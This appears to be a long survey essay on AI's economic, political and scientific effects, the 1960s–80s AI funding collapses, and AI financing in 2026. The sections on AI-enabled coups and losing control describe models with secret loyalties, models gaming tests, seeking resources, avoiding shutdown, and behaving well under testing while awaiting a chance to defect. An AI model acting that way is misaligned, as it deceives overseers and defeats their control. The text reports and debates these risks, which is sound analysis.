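Several prominent economists expect AI to raise growth by much less than Erdil and Besiroglu think possible. According to Conversable Economist, Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large gains will be delayed because growth will not speed up until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

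Economists' published estimates vary widely even for the next decade. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. In a chart of views on jobs, the Carnegie Endowment places Acemoglu among the "patient" and Korinek among the "alarmed". It attributes the debate to disagreement over how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs.

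A long record of steady growth supports economists' caution. But no technology in that record could replace people at nearly everything, so the record is much better evidence about partial automation than about full automation.

### Telling slow diffusion from small effects

For now, productivity figures would be unremarkable whether AI is spreading slowly or its effects are small. The two explanations predict different results for firms that have already reorganized around AI. If slow diffusion is the obstacle, these firms should become more productive than similar firms that have not reorganized, and their lead should grow as they improve their procedures. If the effects are small, the lead should stay small however long they use AI.

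Researchers could test this by following matched firms for five years and comparing how much finished work they produce per hour, such as insurance claims settled or software that people download. Counting drafts or lines of code would exaggerate the gains. Well-managed firms probably adopt new technology first, so the fairest comparison would be within large companies that give AI to some offices a year or two before others.

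The Census survey offers a simpler check. If it shows that most large firms use AI throughout the business, and productivity growth has still not picked up several years later, slow diffusion will no longer be a good explanation. Prices would also be useful evidence. If AI makes legal work or translation much cheaper to produce, competition should lower what customers pay, perhaps before the gains appear in national productivity figures.

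Full automation would be hard to foresee from growth figures. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past trends, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that never will are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Wages in jobs that AI can't yet do may be more informative. Under partial automation, they should rise as that work becomes scarcer. If they instead began to fall along with the cost of computing, few of the hard-to-automate tasks that limit output would be left.

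The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) track employment monthly by age and exposure to AI. If the employment gap between more and less exposed 22-to-25-year-olds spread to people in their thirties and forties, AI would probably be replacing the experience that has protected older workers so far. If the gap closed as firms created new junior jobs, the losses since 2022 would look more like a difficult adjustment.

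## Expected effects on power, politics and daily life

An AI that could do most cognitive work could do the jobs of accountants, scientists, tax inspectors and intelligence analysts. Researchers therefore expect it to affect what people earn, how long they live and who governs them.

### Medicine and science

Dario Amodei made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in enough copies to form a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be more capable than human-level AI. Amodei expects it to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

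Amodei claims that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. These discoveries seem to depend more on ingenuity than on money. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on each other, so many AI systems could look for them at once. Amodei guesses that this would make the rate of discovery at least ten times as fast.

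Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human trials take years. But trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting so small a benefit takes a large study. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

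Clinical trials could still limit the gains more than this suggests. If a drug needs five years of laboratory work and seven years of trials, making the laboratory work instant still leaves patients waiting seven years. AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test, since about nine in ten of those that enter human trials fail. Tripling the success rate would triple the number of new medicines without making any trial faster. Testing ten times as many drugs, however, would require far more volunteers and hospitals than exist. Treatments for aging are especially hard to test because their full effects take decades to appear.

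### Power without many people's cooperation

Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet government told an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of discretion as one of the main things that ties governments to the people they rule. AI that did the work of the security forces would weaken that tie, and could also spot a protest movement before it grew.

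*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might exploit this. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only one person. A company insider could train a model to serve them secretly, and that model might pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a company could keep its best model to itself and use it for hacking, persuasion and strategy that nobody else could match. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, who runs one of the few companies that might be in this position, thinks a country of geniuses in a data center could be the most serious national security threat in a century.

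Competition makes it harder for an AI company to seize power, since several companies have models of similar ability and none of them has an army. Competition would help less if AI greatly sped up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then be worth years of progress at today's pace. It also wouldn't stop a president who already commands the armed forces. The main protection against that is that AI can't yet patrol a street or guard a building, so a ruler would still need many people until robots could do those jobs. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders. It might then refuse them more reliably than a frightened conscript would, but only if outsiders could check that nobody had trained in an exception.

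### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about a future in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people's work, and that this could change through many separate decisions that each look sensible.

1. Firms replace workers with AI because competitors that do so are cheaper and faster. Labor has received around 60% of US national income for a century, and most of that money goes back into things people want. As wages shrink, businesses have less reason to make those things.
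2. Governments come to depend on taxing AI companies instead of workers. They then gain less from educating people or keeping them content. Some oil states already show this pattern, because a ruler who can live on oil revenue has less need of taxpayers' consent.
3. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and advice that people use, and some people turn to it as a friend, therapist or partner. It can test what holds their attention far faster than a human editor could, so ideas can spread because they are hard to resist even if they do harm.
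4. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying, while citizens who might object have less income and get more of their information from AI.

In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but no longer make many decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

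Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and form unions, parties and protest movements, and their expectations can change events before the technology arrives. There are also counterexamples to the oil states. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to upset them.

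Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance, but think it will weaken as people become less necessary. A dockworkers' strike works because ships can't unload without dockworkers. Pensioners no longer work, but their societies still depend on their children's labor. Jedlička's reply is therefore strongest for the early years of automation, while workers can still cause disruption by striking. If they used those years to secure part-ownership of AI and legal limits on its use in policing, the later steps would be less likely. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

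### Losing control of AI systems

The most extreme fear is that AI systems take over. Training rewards results that look right, so a model can learn a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, just as a coding model can learn to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help a model reach almost any goal, so a capable model with the wrong goal might behave well during testing and wait for a chance to pursue it. If AI was running laboratories, computer networks and weapons by then, people might be unable to stop it.

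Several surveys have asked how likely such an outcome is.

| Who answered | Asked | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents | 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe after human-level AI | 18% (average) |
| Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, 661 researchers | 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% (median) |
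| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. The two results from Grace and colleagues can't both be right, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different researchers answered the two questions, and most had probably never tried to put a number on either. The figures are good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but they aren't a reliable estimate of its size. About two-thirds of the 2023 respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

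More discussion doesn't seem to produce agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI debate with sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 20%, and the sceptics put it at around 0.1%.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, rejects the fear that AI will kill us all because it usually depends on the assumption that AI will improve itself without limit. AI has improved parts of its own machinery, but under human direction. Klainerman compares this to trying to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain each other. Training also requires a score for the AI to improve, and nobody can write one down for inventing calculus or quantum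 mechanics.

This is a reasonable argument against an intelligence explosion, but losing control may not require one. Millions of copies of a system only as capable as a skilled person, with access to banks and power grids, could do enormous damage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no sensible organization would give an AI control of anything important until it had proved reliable in smaller jobs, and that ordinary limits on access would contain one that went wrong. People who worry about losing control reply that a deceptive system would do well in the smaller jobs in order to get the larger ones. Researchers could make progress on this question by testing whether models behave the same way when they are confident nobody is checking.

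### Mathematics as an early case

Mathematics in 2026 shows how experts react when AI overtakes them at the most prestigious part of their work. On 11 September, days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a post on one medalist's blog (Tao, 2026). It had more than 7,200 signatures within five days. The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

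*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) explains why solving hard problems used to be a good proxy for progress in mathematics. Anyone who solved one usually had to invent a technique, which other people then learned, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. AI can now supply a proof without a new technique or the learning that followed. It speeds up finding and checking proofs, but a limited number of people still have to explain them, absorb them and work them into the theory of a field. Tao expects proofs to pile up at each of these later stages.

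The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was an extreme example. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof is longer than all the code that people have ever written in Lean. It passed Lean's checks, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Klainerman notes that an explanation of this kind, rather than the proof that preceded it, once transformed algebra. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why.

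However, an AI proof doesn't have to stay obscure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October human experts had made sense of an AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis.

Other mathematicians disagree with the declaration itself. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) points out that many mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a way to do it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan finds it strange that a profession that has for decades rewarded people for publishing results now blames machines for producing them efficiently. In the same piece, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that some human proofs already run to thousands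 of pages that no individual can fully absorb. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues against leaving problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

The dispute over credit has more immediate consequences, because jobs and prizes depend on it. Abrishami found that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% of August's preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which reserves credit for people. OpenAI publishes papers under its company name, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

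Authors also take responsibility for errors and for citing the earlier work they build on. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that nobody can reasonably claim responsibility for the Riemann proof, and that power over science is moving to a few AI companies. The lack of a responsible author matters less for a proof that a program can check than for a medical trial. The concern about power applies to any field where the best results require a model that only its owner can use.

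Understanding may not remain a human specialty either. Tao expects AI to get considerably better at explaining proofs. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also surpass people at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman called this prediction irresponsible because of its effect on young mathematicians. Even if Tsimerman is right, people can still study mathematics for its own sake, as they still play chess, but they may find it harder to become experts. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and discovered a useful fact about sequences on the way. Students who can get the answer at once have less reason to make such attempts. Other professions face the same problem if AI takes over the tasks that beginners learn from.

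### What cheap copies of today's models could do

The upheaval in mathematics came from models that are still below human level, and it would continue even if AI stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues expect that as computing costs keep falling, the work today's models can do will become a cheap commodity, as cloth did when machines began making it. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization". Their examples include searching for new uses for existing drugs and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

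Some of the medical benefits could therefore arrive without human-level AI, but the compressed century that Amodei describes would require it. Mass surveillance doesn't require human-level AI either. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and still couldn't read everyone's letters, but a government with cheap language models could use them to read every message its citizens send. Replacing the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order is much harder, because AI would have to do nearly all of their work, including the physical part.

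The cultural changes involved in gradual disempowerment could begin with today's models, because AI companions and AI-written news are already possible. But governments would stop depending on workers' taxes only if AI replaced most labor, which probably requires both human-level AI and capable robots. A takeover by AI systems would also require abilities well beyond today's, unless people were unusually willing to put today's systems in charge of critical infrastructure.

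Low AI prices help less where people compete with each other. A hospital can benefit from a five-year-old model, but a bank defending its network needs one at least as good as its attackers' model. Genewein and colleagues expect both sides in such contests to spend much more on AI as it gets cheaper, so security could remain expensive even if most other cognitive work becomes cheap.

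## Why AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s

Most of the larger effects described so far would require human-level AI, and research needs continued funding to get there. Funders have lost patience before. Governments cut support for several kinds of AI research between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and both governments and companies withdrew funding in the late 1980s.

### Machine translation

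In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a small set of selected Russian sentences into readable English. The US government wanted to read Soviet science. Over about a decade, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA spent about $19.8 million on machine translation and related work, according to *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, a committee that advised the three agencies. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) estimates that research in the United States received closer to $12–13 million, partly because much of the Air Force's share probably went to computer equipment.

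The translation programs had trouble with words that have several meanings. One system listed every meaning when it couldn't choose between them. In its translation of an article on space biology, which ALPAC printed, the plants in the experiments included the "onion/bow", because one Russian word means both. A human translator would know that a bow isn't a plant, but the program had no such knowledge. The 1954 demonstration had largely avoided the problem by using a tiny vocabulary.

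ALPAC cited a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Those given raw machine output read 21% more slowly than those given human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the machine output narrowed the comprehension gap to 13%. But after eight years of work, Georgetown's corrected machine translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than human ones.

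Human translators were also cheap and plentiful, so even a good program would have saved little money. The whole country spent only about $22 million a year on translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. But most people concluded from the report that machine translation was hopeless, and Hutchins says the report ended substantial US funding of the field for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon afterwards, found few American institutions still working on machine translation.

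Funding had started to decline before the ALPAC report. Georgetown received no more money after 1963 and Harvard's project ended in 1964, although one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. Hutchins also objects that ALPAC compared general systems, some still experimental, with a demonstration built to handle a few sentences. The comparison was an unfair measure of progress, but it showed that the demonstration had revealed little about translating ordinary text.

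### The limits of the perceptron

Research on neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, led to a similar disappointment. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the perceptron with money from the US Navy. It had 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 artificial neurons. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that in 1958 the *New York Times* quoted Rosenblatt as saying the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does.

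A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. Suppose its inputs are two lights, and it should output "yes" when exactly one is on.

1. When only the first light is on, the sum is its weight, w₁, so w₁ must be larger than *t*.
2. When only the second is on, w₂ must be larger than *t* for the same reason.
3. When both are off, the sum is zero and the answer should be no, so *t* can't be below zero.
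4. When both are on, the sum is w₁ + w₂. Each weight is positive and larger than *t*, so the sum is too, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes.

A network with a single layer of neurons cannot solve some problems, whatever its weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described this kind of limit in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding another layer can overcome it, but researchers had no good way to train such a network until a method called backpropagation became widely known in 1986.

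Minsky was also a leader of symbolic AI, an approach that gave computers explicit rules of logic and competed with neural networks for funding. The most popular AI textbook of the late 1970s, by the director of MIT's AI laboratory, did not mention neural networks. It is hard to say how much Minsky's book *Perceptrons* contributed to this neglect, because the computers of the time were too slow to train large networks.

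### The Lighthill report

In Britain, most money for university science came from the Science Research Council. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was an expert on fluids. The AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill later estimated that the review had taken him 39 days, for which he charged £491.40.

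Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered it from an early stage. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). He thinks the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's AI laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Edinburgh had been pressing the council to buy an American computer.

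The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divides AI into three parts. Lighthill approved of two of them, automation for particular jobs and computer models of the brain. He thought the third, work on robots and general problem-solving programs that was meant to connect the other two, had failed, mainly because of what he called the combinatorial explosion.

A program that plans by trying every sequence of choices would have to examine 10^20 sequences if it had ten choices at each of 20 steps. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further ahead in the same time, so better hardware would barely help.

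A rule of thumb that ruled out eight of the ten choices at each step would leave 2^20 sequences, about a million, which the first computer could check in a second. Lighthill accepted that such rules worked, but pointed out that people had to supply them. Chess programs had reached the level of a good county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the human knowledge in them. The machine's contribution was speed. (AlphaZero, described earlier, learned to narrow its search without that help, but not until 2017.)

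The strongest evidence against Lighthill's criticism of AI was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could discuss and move colored blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it but doubted its method would work outside this simple setting. Winograd later came to a similar view, and said SHRDLU's famous conversation had been carefully scripted.

Lighthill's forecasts had mixed success. He was right to accept that general systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge were unrealistic before 2000. He also described computer recognition of handwriting as apparently out of reach, but banks were using it to read checks in the 1990s. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose reply appeared in the same volume, argued that the work Lighthill wanted to cut was basic research into how intelligence works, and that practical applications would suffer without it.

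British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next large program grew out of a meeting in September 1982. By then Lighthill was claiming that his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh by sidelining Michie.

The largest funder of AI research in the United States was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or a commitment to deliver anything specific. Haigh reports that in 1973 Congress barred the agency, now called DARPA, from funding research without a direct military purpose. Congress was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, so disappointment with AI was at most part of the reason.

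### Whether there was a first AI winter

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter from about 1974 to 1980, although the usual history combines these events into one. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also appeared increasingly often in books throughout the decade.

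Haigh thinks the standard account reflects the experience of a few famous laboratories, whose researchers felt the cuts most and later wrote the memoirs. His figures are good evidence that interest grew, but they provide little evidence about funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, and a student who joined in 1977 may never have received a grant.

The 1970s were not an AI winter if the term requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, though British AI and American machine translation lost most of their support and elite American laboratories received money with more conditions. Yearly totals for AI grants from every major agency would show whether smaller universities made up the difference, but Haigh doesn't give any.

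### Expert systems

Nobody disputes the bust of the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, their leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions.

The favorite example of an expert system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON checked whether the parts would fit together and whether any were missing. A typical rule might add a power supply to an order if the disk drives needed more power than the cabinet supplied. The first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications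 of the ACM.

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Governments also spent heavily. Japan had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse, and Feigenbaum persuaded many Americans that it threatened the US lead in computing. DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar program. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

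According to Haigh, Strategic Computing assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers got faster. Supporters of scaling now say something similar about neural networks. The assumption was wrong for expert systems, because faster computers could apply rules more quickly but could not supply missing rules.

### Why the rules failed

Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they became unreliable in cases their rules didn't fully cover. Suppose a medical program has rules for treating infections in adults but none about age. Given a newborn's test results, it may recommend an adult dose. A doctor would notice the problem without having memorized a rule about it.

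The obvious remedy was to add rules, but each new rule could conflict with existing ones. A set of 480 rules contains about 115,000 pairs, and a set ten times as large about 11.5 million. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find those that do. Rules also went out of date whenever the products or procedures they described changed.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the team would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the $40 million the systems saved. A company that saved a tenth as much would have spent more on such a team than it saved. Firms that had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists found that they had to hire even scarcer specialists to maintain them.

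The most ambitious response was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc grew to 30 million rules without reaching that point.

Some systems worked but were not very useful. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved doctors little time. This is an early example of the weak-link problem from the economic models, which people applied to language models only decades later.

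### The warning in 1984

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale described a "worst case scenario" for the next five years (transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI*, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In it, Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. McDermott said that some people called this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He thought the scenario was unlikely.

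Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people, many of whom had only read a book on the subject. When those groups produced little, Schank expected the companies' presidents to complain directly to senior defense officials, who would then cut research as well. The conference audience had reason to take this seriously. When one member asked for successful expert systems other than XCON, John McDermott named several but didn't know how much money they saved or how regularly anyone used them.

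John McDermott nevertheless doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He expected customers whose systems fell short to become better informed and try again, as buyers of ordinary software did. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted that some of the companies would fail but thought that government funding would probably increase. Both expectations were reasonable if enough systems paid for themselves, but too few did.

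### The collapse

The first large market to fail was for Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Their makers included Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that came out of MIT. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers, so they could spread the cost of each new design over more sales and improve their machines faster. Soon a cheaper Sun could run the same programs well enough. The market collapsed in 1987, and Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year.

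At the end of 1987 DARPA also abandoned its self-driving vehicle. Speech recognition had gone well, but most of the other AI projects had disappointed and the budget was shrinking. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The agency moved its computer research toward high-performance computing for numerical problems.

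Japan's Fifth Generation project ran until 1992, rather than ending early as Drew McDermott had imagined, and cost roughly $400 million. Its engineers built fast parallel computers for logical reasoning, but few people used them because ordinary computers had caught up with these too. The project never produced the computers that could converse.

This time interest fell along with funding. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that AAAI was still worried about an AI winter in 1993–95. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

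Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed academic ideas, and start-ups with university connections sold both in the same years. Oracle and its competitors prospered because ordinary companies could use their databases without hiring a research team. So a technology that customers could run themselves survived the excitement of the 1980s.

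### What survived

Research continued in the areas that had lost favor, often under other names such as machine learning or pattern recognition. *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as becoming more varied once researchers lost faith in the dominant methods.

Neural networks benefited most in the end. Geoffrey Hinton and others used backpropagation to train networks with several layers, overcoming the limit Minsky and Papert had described. Yann LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988 and built networks that read handwriting, and American banks used them to process checks. The web later supplied millions of images to learn from, and the video-game industry paid to develop the graphics chips that made training fast enough. In the 2012 image-recognition contest, a network trained on these chips had an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

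Some of the failed programs were useful too. DARPA's vehicle project funded Navlab, a group at Carnegie Mellon whose work became a foundation for later self-driving cars. Rule-based software became an ordinary feature of databases, though people didn't call it AI there. Peter Toma, who had worked on Georgetown's translation project, later developed Systran, a commercial system that the US Air Force and the European Commission used for decades.

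It is hard to say how much the AI winters delayed progress. With more money in 1975, researchers might have found better ways to train neural networks sooner. They would still have lacked the necessary data and chips, which took another 35 years to arrive and came mostly from outside AI.

### Which conditions hold in 2026

Both periods of cuts involved a small number of funders. When Congress changed the rules for one agency, the change affected AI laboratories across the United States. In 2026 the money comes from customers, shareholders, lenders and several governments, so no single decision could remove it all. Senator cites an estimate of more than $252 billion in corporate investment in AI in 2024, compared with about $3 billion in today's money for expert systems in 1985. But many private investors can still leave at the same time, as the fall in AI shares this autumn suggested.

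The most important difference is that AI now has paying customers. Haigh thinks early AI depended so heavily on government agencies because it had produced little that anyone could sell. Today hundreds of millions of people use language models, and many companies pay for them. That revenue may not cover the cost of training a company's next model, but it would provide some support for existing systems if investors lost interest in human-level AI.

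The failure of results to transfer from demonstrations to ordinary work applies only partly to today's AI. Language models translate unprepared text well, discuss far more than blocks on a table and don't need anyone to write their rules. But they still do much worse on companies' own work than benchmarks suggest, and people have to check what they produce. Eight of ALPAC's translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, and about as many found it easier. If checking stays expensive, customers could be disappointed for much the same reason as the buyers of expert systems.

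Cheaper substitutes are a threat again, but mostly to particular companies. In the 1960s, the substitute for machine translation was a human translator, so choosing it meant doing without AI. Now the usual substitute for an expensive frontier model is a smaller or older model. These cheaper models could ruin a developer that had borrowed heavily, as Sun's workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines, even if the use of AI kept growing.

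Bold public promises about AI are as common as ever. Herbert Simon's forecasts in the 1960s looked about twenty years ahead, whereas Hassabis and Legg have named dates no more than three years away, so investors will soon be able to check their forecasts. After twenty years, Simon's followers had little to show. Today's laboratories have produced proofs of famous conjectures and software that people pay for, and most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. A missed date would probably do less damage than it did in the 1980s, unless companies had borrowed money expecting to meet it.

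During both earlier funding collapses, computers kept improving because offices, banks and later video-game players paid for them, and neural networks eventually benefited. AI companies are now among the chip industry's most important customers, so if they stopped buying chips, the hardware needed for a later AI revival might also improve more slowly.

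## Whether a financial crash would stop progress

Frontier AI has many more sources of funding than the laboratories of the 1980s had, but several of them depend on one another. Investors began to worry about this in autumn 2026, and shares in AI companies fell sharply. A crash would slow research mainly by cutting funding for new chips and training runs, so how much it slowed research would depend heavily on who provides that funding.

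### How frontier AI is paid for

The largest share comes from four technology companies with profitable older businesses, such as advertising and office software. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their capital spending (buildings and equipment, now largely data centers) exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies raised their full-year spending forecasts between January and October.

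| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | About $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | About $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts imply spending of a little over $200 billion in the last quarter, about the same as in the third.

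Revenue from AI is much smaller. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion for its own in February 2026. Both have grown since, but the economist Dean Baker, who warned of the US housing bubble years before it burst, points out that growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter (*The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, 2026). Training is also expensive. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop.

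Developers cover the difference by selling shares. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, found that developers of frontier models raised $294 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, up from $93 billion in all of 2025. It also puts AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion. Some of the biggest borrowers are "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI chips and rent them out.

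Suppliers also fund their own customers. NVIDIA has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, all of which use its chips. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on NVIDIA chips, and the chips cost a quarter of their price to make. NVIDIA gets the $10 billion back as sales, so it has acquired a $10 billion stake for $2.5 billion in manufacturing costs. But if the laboratory fails, NVIDIA loses both the stake and a customer. Deals like this also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much chip demand would remain without NVIDIA's investments.

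### The autumn sell-off

Lenders became nervous before most shareholders did. *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* (Baker, 2026) reports that the interest rate on CoreWeave's long-term debt passed 16% in mid-October, twice the level at which bonds count as junk. Repaying $1 billion over five years costs about $305 million a year at 16% and $250 million at 8%, a big difference for a company whose chips lose value quickly. Some observers still expected a slowdown without a crash. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a JPMorgan strategist who thought investors were simply starting to distinguish between companies and ways of financing them.

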